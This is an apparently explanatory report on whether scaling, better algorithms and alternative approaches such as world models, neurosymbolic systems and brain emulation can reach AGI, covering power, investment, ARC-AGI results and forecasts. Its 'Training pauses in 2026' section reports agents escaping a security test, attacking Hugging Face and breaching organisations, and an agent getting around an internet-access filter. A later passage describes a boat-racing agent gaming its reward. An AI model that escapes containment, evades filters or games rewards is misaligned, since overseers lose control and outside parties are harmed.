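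Electricity costs much less than chips; the 2024 study estimated that building and running gas power stations for H100s would add about 20% to the chips' price. The main difficulty is delay. A gas or solar plant can be ready in under two years, but new American power plants had recently waited an average of five years to connect to the grid, and transmission lines typically take about ten years to build. Companies can avoid some of the delay by generating power on site or by splitting a training run between regions. Data centres linked by an 11,000-kilometre loop of fibre could still synchronise about 240 million times in 300 days, enough for a run much larger than the one projected for 2030.

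The fourfold trend would nevertheless run into the size of the electricity supply soon after 2030. Suppose that a run draws 6 gigawatts in 2030, that runs stop getting longer, and that chips continue to become 1.28 times as efficient each year. The power required then grows by a factor of 4/1.28, or about 3.1, every year. The United States generated 477 gigawatts on average in 2023:

| Year | Power for one run | Share of 2023 US generation |
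|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 6 gigawatts | 1.3% |
| 2031 | 19 gigawatts | 4% |
| 2032 | 59 gigawatts | 12% |
| 2033 | 183 gigawatts | 38% |
| 2034 | 572 gigawatts | 120% |

The power needed for a single training run would pass a tenth of US electricity generation in 2032 and exceed all of it in 2034. If training compute grew only 2.5-fold a year after 2030, the power needed would pass a tenth in about 2033 and exceed the total by 2037.

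### Who is paying?

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft do much of the spending. In January 2026 they planned to invest at least $640 billion that year, mostly in data centres and chips. Tom's Hardware put the total at about $725 billion after their first-quarter results. By October it was $720 billion to $740 billion, according to Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*. Microsoft had just cut its plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were delivering capacity late. The table combines his figures with the companies' free cash flow, the money left from operations after investment, as given by Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. All amounts are in billions of dollars:

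| Company | 2026 plan, January | 2026 plan, October | Free cash flow, third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | −33.5 |
| Alphabet | 175 to 185 | 195 to 205 | −9.1 |
| Meta | 115 to 135 | 135 to 145 | −2.1 |
| Microsoft | Over 140 (estimate) | 170 | +18.6 |

The companies are now investing nearly all the cash their operations generate. In the first nine months of 2026, they spent $496.7 billion on equipment and buildings and generated $498 billion in operating cash, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*. A year earlier, operating cash exceeded investment by $144.3 billion. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports that these four companies and Oracle also issued $218 billion of bonds in the same nine months. It cites a Bank of America estimate that investment could reach $1,163 billion in 2027, about $163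 billion more than the companies' cash flow would cover.

Demand is growing quickly too. Google's cloud business grew 102.6% over the year to the third quarter and Microsoft's Azure grew 48%, according to company figures reported in ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה*. But cloud revenue includes much besides AI, and some of it comes from AI developers that are spending investors' money.

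The developers' own revenue is less certain. OpenAI's finance chief put its annualised revenue at over $20 billion in 2025. More recent figures come from unnamed sources. Axios reported nearly $70 billion for OpenAI in September 2026, and Reuters reported over $65 billion for Anthropic at the end of July. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic was spending close to $40 billion a year on compute in the third quarter. If both Anthropic figures are right, it was spending about 60% of its revenue on compute.

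The 2024 study suggested that over $20 billion in first-year revenue from a model like GPT-5 would help persuade companies to keep scaling. OpenAI appears to have reached that level, though from more than one model. The next increase is much harder to finance because the largest buyers can no longer pay for it from spare cash. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027 to 2029. Matching the progress of the six or so years after ChatGPT's 2022 release would then take another 20 to 25 years. This forecast could be wrong if AI revenue becomes large enough to fund further expansion, which its recent growth makes possible.

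### How much can better algorithms make up for?

Better algorithms reduce the need for chips, power and money, and sometimes for data. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, or 2.5-fold. The 95% interval is 0.1 to 0.8, which makes an enormous difference over time. The table shows how long it would take before a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP could match what a run of 2 × 10^29 would achieve with today's algorithms:

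| Orders of magnitude a year | Yearly improvement | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3-fold | 26 years |
| 0.4 | 2.5-fold | 6.5 years |
| 0.8 | 6.3-fold | About 3 years |

Genewein and colleagues' estimate of at least threefold a year gives five and a half years or less. Algorithms could therefore make up for a hardware slowdown almost completely or hardly at all. They may also improve more slowly if hardware does, because researchers need compute to test new ideas. Epoch AI estimates that experiments use about a third of the power that goes to AI.

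### Is longer reasoning too expensive?

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that companies can't spread the cost of longer reasoning over more requests, as they could with the cost of pretraining. A company pays for training once, so a $1 billion training run adds 10 cents to each request if the model serves 10 billion requests, and one cent if it serves 100 billion. But if a model has to write ten times as much to solve a problem, each request costs about ten times as much, however many customers there are. Ord also thinks that reinforcement learning improves models very little for the compute it uses.

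Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* replies that the cost of reaching any level of ability falls rapidly, so the burden may not last. It adds that data on how reinforcement learning scales are scarce, and that the methods have probably become much more efficient since OpenAI's early reasoning models. Price data support the first point, although estimates vary widely. *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?* cites an Epoch finding that the price of a given level of performance falls by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) also found rapid falls, but noted that much of the progress on advanced tests had required more expensive models. Ord and Epoch can therefore both be right, because the first AGI might be very expensive to run and a similar one might be cheap a year or two later.

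A rising bill also doesn't prove that AI is becoming less economical, since models now take on longer tasks. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that frontier models complete tasks at their 50% time horizon for about 3% of what a person would cost, and that this share hasn't risen as models have improved. But half of the attempts at such tasks fail, and someone has to check which ones. If a person takes a tenth as long to check the work as to do the task, the checking costs more than the AI.

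### Training pauses in 2026

In 2026, companies also paused training even though they had the hardware to continue. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a security test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks after its models had breached three organisations during tests, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got around a filter on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused training, testing and other work in which its most capable models could use tools, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of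 top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. More chips would not have shortened that pause, because OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

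## Which abilities might scaling fail to supply?

Even with enough chips and electricity, scaling might fail to produce an ability that general intelligence needs. Critics have named several candidates, including learning from few examples, learning on the job and understanding the physical world. Some of their claims have already proved wrong, while others still look as plausible as when they were made.

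### Learning from little data

Today's AI models train on far more data than people learn from, and critics such as Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, take this as evidence that the models learn in the wrong way. A child hears roughly two to seven million words a year, so at most about 90 million by the age of thirteen. DeepSeek V4 trained on 32 trillion tokens, or about 24 trillion words, which is at least 260,000 times as many. For driving, Florida requires learners to log 50 supervised hours, or about 1,500 miles at 30 miles an hour. Transformer reports that Waymo's self-driving cars have covered more than 200 million miles, plus billions in simulation.

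The word count leaves out everything that a child sees. LeCun estimates that the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second. By the age of four, after about 16,000 waking hours, a child has received

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10^14 bytes

At 4 bytes per token, DeepSeek V4's training text comes to about 1.3 × 10^14 bytes, nearly the same amount. But blind children also learn to talk, so vision cannot explain most of the gap in learning language. The count also leaves out evolution, which gave the child a brain suited to learning language, and the much wider range of things the model learns, from tax law to dozens of languages. Driving lessons likewise build on sixteen years of seeing and moving.

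The BabyLM Challenge tests what a model can learn from about as many words as a child encounters. In 2023, contestants trained models on at most 100 million words, and the best entries scored about as well on grammar tests as models trained on trillions. Those entries were trained on the same text many times, and grammar is only a small part of what a large model learns.

Making models bigger reduces their need for data, but leaves it far above a child's. Under the refitted Chinchilla formula, an infinitely large model would need about 190 billion tokens to reach the loss that Chinchilla reached with 1.4 trillion. Those 190 billion tokens are still about 1,500 times as much language as a thirteen-year-old has heard. If the formula holds at that extreme, closing this gap in training requires a different method.

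Optimists reply that this gap doesn't matter much. Dwarkesh Patel's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* sets out their case, which concedes that models are "1/1-millionth as sample efficient as humans during training". They think the important measure is how quickly the finished model learns within a session, and models have made real progress on it. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra learned a set of unfamiliar games in fewer moves than the typical person needed.

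The optimists propose more reinforcement learning on more kinds of task. Patel, a podcaster who follows AI research closely, points out that this works best when a thousand copies of a model can attempt the same task in identical simulations. Software is ideal for this, but a thousand agents can't practise the same purchase on Amazon, because Amazon would detect and block them, so developers have to build imitation websites by hand. He thinks this is one reason why models have learned computer use more slowly than programming. Running a company is even harder to practise, because nobody can restart one a thousand times.

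### Learning after training

Companies usually fix a model's weights before release and serve the same weights to everyone. The model can use a correction for the rest of a conversation, or store it in a file, but its weights don't change. Patel called this lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" in June 2025 and doubted that anyone would solve it within a few years. Ilya Sutskever later agreed, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*.

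The main technical reason for fixing the weights is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material destroys old skills. A single unit with two inputs is enough to show it. Suppose the unit should output 3 for inputs 2 and 1, and training has set both weights to 1. It then has to learn to output 0 for inputs 1 and 2. Training on the new example alone changes the weights to 0.4 and −0.2, which gives the right answer:

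0.4 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0

But the output for the old example is now 0.6 instead of 3. Training on a mixture of both examples would have found weights of 2 and −1, which handle both. Developers therefore mix old data into new training, which is slow and expensive for a large model.

There are other reasons to keep a model's weights fixed after release. Users could deliberately teach a model to be racist, and any change makes earlier safety tests less informative. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of updating a released model is "loss of certification", because the test reports and security reviews all refer to one particular set of weights. In IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, IBM engineer Gabe Goodhart says customers trust a model partly because they expect it to work today if it worked yesterday. He adds that a model that keeps learning might behave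 differently for different users.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight ways of updating a model with 8 billion parameters. The researchers taught the model to use software tools, then to answer questions about finance, then biology. One method, GEPA, rewrites the model's instructions without changing its weights. It raised the finance score by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain disappeared during the biology stage. SDFT, which trains the weights but keeps the model close to its previous version, was the only method to finish with all three scores at or above their starting levels.

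The results were different for facts that had been revised on Wikipedia. SDFT was poor at replacing outdated facts, and it lowered the model's score on unchanged facts from about 0.30 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reinforcement learning handled the revisions better but did badly at predicting share prices from company filings, where the reward was mostly noise. No method handled every kind of change. The team tested only one small model, so the ranking might differ for larger ones.

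Language models have trouble learning even single facts. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes teaching twenty facts to models one after another. The models could easily recite a new fact but were worse at using it, and later facts interfered with earlier ones. Sometimes a model no longer used a fact but still gave it a raised probability, which suggests the information was still there.

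The usual remedy is to store past conversations in a database and insert the relevant parts into the text that the model is working on. If this text can be long enough, the model's weights may never need to change. Someone who hears or reads 150 words a minute for six months of full-time work takes in about 9 million words, or 12 million tokens. Several companies already offer models that can handle one to two million tokens at a time, so six months of work is only about six to twelve times too long. Finding the relevant parts is harder than storing them, though. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms*, published in August 2026, criticizes Claude's memory for often bringing up irrelevant facts about the user.

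Google has tried changing the network instead. Its Titans design adds a small memory module that updates its own weights whenever it receives surprising input, while the main network stays fixed. A later prototype, Hope, has parts that change at different speeds and beat a standard transformer on tests of language and common sense. Goodhart says these results don't solve forgetting.

In November 2026 Jiajun Fan and colleagues reported that a model with 27 billion parameters had edited its own weights. Faisal (2026), in *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights*, says that the model studied its failures on mathematics problems and then solved about 32 more of 490 new ones, a gain of 6.6 percentage points. Downes (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, thinks the paper may come to be seen as a major turning point. But the headline edit was quite narrow, since it only weakened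 an internal pattern associated with running out of space before finishing an answer. An employee has to do more than correct a bad habit like this one, because the job also requires learning new facts and skills for years without losing old ones.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that continual learning might be easier than it looks, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. The research published this year has not provided one. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI still expects scaling to produce something "indistinguishable from how humans do it". Long memories and fast learning within a session might also be enough for many jobs.

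### ARC-AGI and the prediction about new problems

François Chollet published the ARC-AGI test in 2019 to measure whether a system can solve problems unlike any it has seen. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of a pair into the second, for example by filling every closed shape with yellow, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. People find most of the puzzles easy, but GPT-3 scored 0%.

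In October 2024, Knoop and Chollet argued in *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* that language models retrieve memorised programs and fail when a task is even slightly unfamiliar. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, had scored only 21% on ARC-AGI. "You cannot purely scale the current approach and get there," Chollet said. He expected a solution to need program synthesis as well, with neural networks guiding a search through combinations of simple operations.

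Two months later, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with far more compute. Chollet suggested that o3 was in effect searching through programs written in ordinary language. OpenAI described it as a language model trained with reinforcement learning. If both descriptions are accurate, Chollet was right about the kind of reasoning required but wrong that engineers would have to add a separate search system.

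A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, appeared in 2025. ARC Prize, the non-profit that Knoop and Chollet founded to run a competition on these puzzles, reports that the best entry that year scored 24% at $0.20 per task. In July 2026 Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4%, though it didn't have to run within the competition's tight limits on computing.

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with simple games in March 2026. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal by acting. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains how the score for each level rewards efficiency:

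score = (human moves / AI moves)², up to a maximum of 1

An AI that takes 20 moves where a person takes 10 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more. At launch, the human move count came from the second-best of ten first-time players.

Scores rose very quickly on ARC Prize's standard set-up:

| Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (March 2026) | 0.37% |
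| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% |

Astra also scored 99.9% with a different harness, the software that connects a model to the game. Suppose a model works out on its twelfth move that red blocks open doors. With the Standard harness, it remembers this later only if it wrote it in its notes. The Provider Adapter harness carries the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and summarises the history when it gets too long. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, runs with the adapter were about 3.7 times faster and used 49% fewer tokens on the games that both harnesses solved.

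The harness mattered more than how much the model reasoned. With reasoning set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter, 34 points more than at maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises the widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8% because the scores came from different harnesses. In the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Sol had already reached 38.3% in OpenAI's own test, with settings similar to the adapter's.

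OpenAI argued in July that the standard set-up hid what its models could do. Chollet accepted that general settings available to every customer are fair, as long as testers report them, but he considered software built for the benchmark unfair. The adapter result shows that Astra can learn these games when it keeps its train of thought, and the Standard result suggests that it still isn't good at deciding what to write down. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to manage with its own notes.

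Astra used fewer moves than the median successful player on 96% of levels and 51.7% fewer on average, although ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines. The median is an easier standard than the second-best of ten, and only moves count, so the model can think for any length of time between them. Astra recorded the games in its own compact algebraic shorthand, much like the symbolic programs that Chollet had said neural networks were bad at producing.

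Even so, ARC Prize does not call Astra an AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and it said when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove that ability. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same move in the same position always has the same result, whereas a new job has none of these features. But Chollet had also said in advance that rapid gains would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, so it would be inconsistent to dismiss the result now.

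Developers may have trained recent models on games similar to those in ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a private set of puzzle games called Witness, on which Opus 5 improved far less over Opus 4.8 than it had on ARC-AGI-3. When a game combined rules in an unusual way, Opus 5 did worse than Opus 4.8. One would expect this if Opus 5 had partly learned the genre, though nobody outside Anthropic knows what data it was trained on. A fairer test of whether models can solve new problems would keep the format secret as well as the answers.

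### Reliability

METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025, gave it a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. METR assumes that success falls with task length along a curve of the form

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the time a skilled person needs, h is the 50% horizon and k sets how steeply the curve falls. The two horizons imply that k is about 0.58. On the same curve, Opus 4.5 would succeed 95% of the time only on tasks of about two minutes, and 99% of the time on tasks of about seven seconds. METR's data can't support estimates that precise, partly because a few faulty tasks would ruin a 99% score. But they show how far a good 50% horizon can be from the dependability that an employer expects.

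Errors also accumulate when each step depends on the last. In the agent experiment in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, a small model operated a copy of Gmail. After training, it completed 60% of one-step tasks, 40% of three-step chains, 20% of five-step chains and 6.7% of ten-step chains. The ten-step result is better than the 0.6% (0.6^10) that independent errors would predict, but the model still failed more than 90% of these chains, which an office worker would find easy.

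Optimists reply that reliability improves along with other abilities. METR's original study found that the 80% and 50% horizons had grown at similar rates. If both double every four and a half months, the 80% horizon will reach today's 50% horizon in about fifteen months, so the reliability gap seems to delay progress rather than block it.

Progress may be slower on work that programs can't grade. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), Ramez Naam interprets OpenAI's results on its own real research tasks as flat during 2026, even though scores on general tests kept rising. If he is right, better test scores aren't yet leading to better work on the tasks OpenAI most wants to automate. But this is one commentator's interpretation of one company's data, and it would take results from several more models to tell whether the lack of progress is lasting or temporary.

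### Understanding the physical world

LeCun said in a 2022 interview that a model trained only on text, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because nobody writes such things down. Within a year, chatbots were correctly answering questions about this example. Text evidently contains more about everyday physics than he expected, although answering a question is much easier than moving the object.

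Robots are a better test. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success in November 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. At that rate, a line handling 1,000 parts a day would have 40 failures a day. Factories are also orderly, with known parts in expected positions. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on simulated robot tasks, which are more varied but leave out real friction and broken grippers.

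Google's Genie 3, a model that generates video, turns a written description into a realistic scene that an AI agent can explore, but the scene lasts only a few minutes and allows little beyond walking and jumping. World Labs, a start-up founded by the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li, says that video-generating models, including its own, show "what a viewer would see, not what is". A generated city may look perfect from above but become incoherent when someone drives through it. Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model company Odyssey, told Transformer that current general models are "sort of GPT-2 equivalents".

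One remedy is to collect more data. First-person video of ordinary chores is scarce, so start-ups pay people to wear cameras while they cook and do laundry. This is still scaling, but the data costs more than text. LeCun, however, thinks the method itself has to change.

### LeCun's world models

A world model predicts what will happen next, often depending on what an agent does. A video generator has to predict every pixel, including the unpredictable movement of each leaf on a tree. LeCun's Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA, predicts a summary instead. One network, the encoder, turns each scene into a list of numbers. A second network takes the numbers for the present scene, and in some versions an action, and predicts the numbers for a later scene. Training reduces

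error = distance between predicted summary and actual summary

The encoder can therefore drop details that nobody could predict, such as the leaves, and keep those that matter, such as an approaching car. But it could also reduce the error to zero by giving every scene the same numbers, which would make the summary useless. One way researchers prevent this is by computing the actual summary with a slowly changing copy of the encoder.

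A robot plans by generating many sequences of actions, predicting the summary that each would lead to, and carrying out the sequence whose predicted summary is closest to the summary of its goal. Meta trained V-JEPA 2 on over a million hours of video and then on less than 62 hours of recordings from robots. In laboratories that were not in its training data, the system picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in 65% to 80% of attempts. This result is impressive for so little robot data and is the best evidence so far for LeCun's approach.

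However, the tasks were short, and a person had to supply pictures of the goals. Nobody has shown that a JEPA can plan a week's work or handle an abstract goal such as entering a new market. LeCun wants future systems to plan at several levels, from broad aims to individual movements, and his start-up AMI Labs is working on this. In a March 2026 paper with Emmanuel Dupoux and Jitendra Malik, he proposed a controller that decides when a system should learn by watching and when by acting, as The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don’t learn on their own* explains. The proposal describes what the controller should do, but building one that works would be much harder.

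### Silver's learning from experience

David Silver wants to train AI without any human data. His approach follows AlphaZero, a DeepMind program from 2017 that learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself. Its neural network takes a position and outputs promising moves and an estimate of who will win. A search uses these outputs to look ahead and usually finds a better move than the network's first choice. After each game, training adjusts the network's move suggestions towards the moves the search rated highly, and its estimates towards the actual result. The improved network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats.

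AlphaZero beat Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, in a 1,000-game match with 155 wins, 6 losses and the rest drawn. It learned without studying any human games, so its knowledge of chess could exceed ours. But it needed about 44 million training games, roughly 240 times the 180,000 or so that a person would play at ten games a day for fifty years.

This is practical in chess because a computer can play a game in seconds and the rules say who won. Most tasks in life take longer and have no such clear measure of success. OpenAI trained an agent to race a boat in a video game that gave points for hitting targets, and the agent learned to keep circling to collect points instead of finishing the race. A badly chosen reward for an AI running a hospital could do much more harm. Marblestone, now head of Convergent Research, thinks that language models may be easier to make safe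 because they start from human writing and absorb roughly normal values from it.

Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, has no product yet. Since language models already use reinforcement learning, his distinctive claim is that starting without human text will eventually work better. AlphaZero supports this for board games, but no comparable result exists for open-ended tasks.

### Neurosymbolic systems

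Neurosymbolic AI combines a neural network that generates possibilities with explicit rules or programs that manipulate or check them exactly. AlphaProof is probably the most impressive example so far.

Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist, makes a stronger claim for the approach, arguing that a language model with fixed weights can only recombine what it has learned. He compares the model to a dense net that always has small holes, however much data goes into it. His company, Unreasonable Labs, adds a changing graph of concepts. It says its system proposed a layered sheet, modelled on a butterfly's wing, when an engineer asked for a strong, light and flexible material. But when two journalists from the publication Transformer gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same problem, it produced something similar. Scientists had been publishing papers on such structures for decades, so neither answer shows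 that a system invented a new concept.

AI-written mathematics is a more serious problem for Cao's claim. Language models have proved previously unproved theorems, and most mathematicians also produce proofs by recombining known ideas in new ways. thezvi reports that Anthropic used Claude to cut its proof of the Riemann hypothesis from 17.4 million lines of Lean to 76,000. Cao could still say that none of this required a truly new concept, but he would need to explain how to recognise one.

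In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe AlexNot, a symbolic system with no neural network that searches for short programs that reproduce the example grids in ARC-AGI-2. It solved 13.33% of a public set for about $0.000035 per task, thousands of times less than the 2025 competition winner cost. Combined with the winner's neural network, it reached 31.53%, which supports their view that symbolic search and neural networks work better together.

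AlexNot's weakness is that it relies on built-in detectors for patterns that people expect to matter, as Cyc relied on hand-written common sense. Opus 5 solved about 90% of similar puzzles. Symbolic methods are much cheaper where they work, but so far their builders have had to know a lot about the problem in advance.

### How to tell a real limit from a temporary one

Most of the claims that have failed were predictions that a model would never give a certain answer. Examples are LeCun's claim about the pushed table and Chollet's statement that "you cannot add numbers with a Transformer", which reasoning models made obsolete by writing out the steps. Such claims are easy to refute because any training that produces the answer is enough, including training on similar questions. The claims that still stand are about how systems learn and work. Models still need far more data to learn than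 people do, most have fixed weights after release, and models are much less dependable than their best results suggest.

If a gap shrinks as models improve, scaling may eventually close it. The gap on ARC-AGI-3 nearly vanished in six months. The 80% time horizon remains well below the 50% horizon but grows with it, so moderate reliability seems to be delayed rather than unattainable. The amount of training data needed falls only slowly as models grow, and the fitted formula suggests that greater size alone will never reduce it to a child's level. A gap that widens with size would be the clearest warning. *CLaaS* (2026) cites a finding that larger models forget more when they learn new tasks, but that study covered only models with about 1 to 7 billion parameters. Fan's team found that self-repair, by contrast, improved with size.

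A workaround may also be good enough, since a model with excellent notes may never need to change its weights. One test would be to put a system in an unfamiliar job for six months, with no engineer adjusting it, and compare its mistakes in the last month with those in the first. A person would make far fewer by the end. If larger models with longer memories improve just as much, fixed weights were only an inconvenience. Patel was right if the models keep repeating their early mistakes.

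## Which route is expected to arrive first, and do the routes help one another?

Forecasters who have compared the routes mostly expect a learned system to reach AGI first and a brain emulation to follow decades later. But survey questions are usually about when AGI will arrive rather than how, and the two most relevant surveys on methods date from early 2025. Forecasts for the exact route are hard to find, perhaps because a proof that P equals NP could come at any time or never.

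### What experts say about methods

In AAAI (2025), a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The association surveyed 475 people, of whom about two thirds worked mainly in academia, 19% worked in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. The 76% may be based on far fewer than 475 answers, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered the ones on robots and other embodied AI.

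The 76% shows doubt about the methods of early 2025, but it doesn't show support for brain emulation or constraint solvers. The question covered all current approaches and left open what would work instead. Fortune (2025) took the result as support for Yann LeCun, who had just said that larger language models alone would not lead to human-level AI. LeCun could answer "very unlikely" because he expected a different kind of learned system to succeed, but so could someone who expected language models to succeed after one more invention.

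The association also asked what minimum share of symbolic techniques, meaning explicit rules and logic, an AI would need for human-level reasoning. Of those who answered, 61.8% said at least half. According to Brodsky's *Beyond big models*, Francesca Rossi, who led the report, also favours combining neural networks with structured reasoning. It's hard to know what respondents meant by a share, though, because a system like AlphaProof, which has a neural network and a Lean checker, could be called half symbolic or almost entirely learned.

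The answers are also old for this field. When the report came out in March 2025, no AI had reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad, and GPT-5 was months from release. Some respondents would presumably be less sceptical now. Others could say that the later progress came from new training methods, so their doubts about the older ones were right.

*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) compared learned systems with brain simulations more directly. In February and March 2025, Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people about "digital minds", defined as computer systems capable of subjective experience. Respondents thought brain simulations were the type most likely to be capable of experience in principle, but they expected the first digital mind to be a learned system. Those answers make sense together only if respondents expected working brain simulations to arrive late.

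However, the survey was about consciousness, and an AGI might not be conscious. Most respondents (89%) thought digital minds were unlikely to arrive before AGI. The sample included 18 digital minds researchers and 18 specialists in AI research and policy. Caviola and Saad warn that it probably over-represents people who think digital minds are likely or important.

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive vary too much to rank routes whose expected dates are close. Sarma and colleagues report that prediction markets and compute-based models put AGI in the 2030s. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, gives a median expert forecast of 2050, assuming AGI arrives before 2100 and using a demanding definition. Sarma and colleagues also report that the median in a large survey of researchers moved 13 years earlier from one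 survey to the next, and that rewording a question can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years. Only a gap of several decades, like the one between learned systems and emulation, is clearly larger than these differences.

### When might a brain emulation arrive?

As of October 2025, 434 forecasters on Metaculus, a website that scores people's published forecasts for accuracy, gave human brain emulation a 1% chance of being the first successful route to human-level digital intelligence (Metaculus, *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route to human-level digital intelligence?*, 2016). To count, the emulated human must be functioning, lasting and sane, and must come before any other digital system that matches most or all core human cognitive abilities. On a separate question, 173 forecasters gave a median date of November 2073 for the first full emulation of a human brain, with a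 range from 2042 to 2207 (Metaculus, *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?*, 2019).

An older forecast that still circulates gives whole brain emulation a 50% chance of arriving by 2064. *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* credits it to Anders Sandberg, co-author of the 2008 roadmap, and it probably comes from Sandberg (2014), *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*. A Monte Carlo model picks a random value for each uncertain input, such as how fast scanning improves, calculates the resulting date, and repeats this many times. If that paper is the source, 2064 is the date by which half the runs of one researcher's model had succeeded, not the result of a poll of neuroscientists. The model's assumptions also date from a decade before anyone had mapped an adult fly's brain.

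Emulation is hard to forecast partly because it requires several technologies, and the last one to be ready determines the date. *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century* (2014) lists four necessary technologies: scanning a brain, turning the scan into a model, running the model, and simulating a body and its surroundings. If each had an independent 50% chance of being ready by a given year, the chance of having all four would be about 6%.

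AGI could speed up work on mind uploading, but in November 2025 Metaculus forecasters put the chance of uploading happening by five years after AGI at only 1% (will_aldred, 2024). Even a very capable AI would have to wait for tissue to be preserved, stained and imaged, and learning how synapses change over days requires watching living neurons for days. Researchers would also want to test the whole process on mice first. If the first human scan missed a molecule that turned out to matter, they would have to start again with another brain.

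An early emulation would also be expensive to run. On Metaculus, 41 forecasters gave a median estimate of $7,620 for one hour of the first emulated person's experience, with a range from $138 to $381,000. The median is about 380 times a $20 hourly wage. That might be worth paying for a particular person's memories or judgement, but hardly for ordinary office work. Emulation therefore looks more like something AGI might eventually make possible than a route to AGI, unless governments halt other AI development for decades.

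### Why scaling is easier to extrapolate

Scaling is the only route whose main inputs have grown steadily for a long time. Genewein and colleagues report that compute per dollar has grown steadily for six decades, and the compute used in the largest training runs for about one decade. Better algorithms have also made each unit of compute more effective at a fairly steady rate, mostly through many small improvements. If these trends last until the end of the decade, developers will have about a thousand times today's effective compute.

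The same extrapolation for brain mapping has little data behind it. Biologists published the wiring of the worm's roughly 300 neurons in 1986, and the final map of the male fly's 166,700 neurons appeared in 2026. A line through those two points doubles the number of neurons every 4.4 years and reaches the human brain's 86 billion in about 2109. If researchers finished a mouse map in 2031, in line with Schons's hope that one could take about five years, a line from the fly to the mouse would reach the human brain in about 2037. That one map would bring the date forward by more than 70 years. Neither line predicts when anyone could turn a human brain map into a working emulation.

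The other routes are also hard to forecast. Constraint solvers solve more problems from one competition to the next, but nobody knows how much progress towards general intelligence that represents. Brain-inspired AI, as Byrnes describes it, depends on an algorithm that nobody has found.

When a route has no trend to extrapolate, its arrival date is uncertain, but it could still arrive early. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that someone finds the brain's learning algorithm. The median wait is 34 years, but there is a 10% chance of a discovery in the next five. People who compare only median dates will overlook the possibility of an early discovery.

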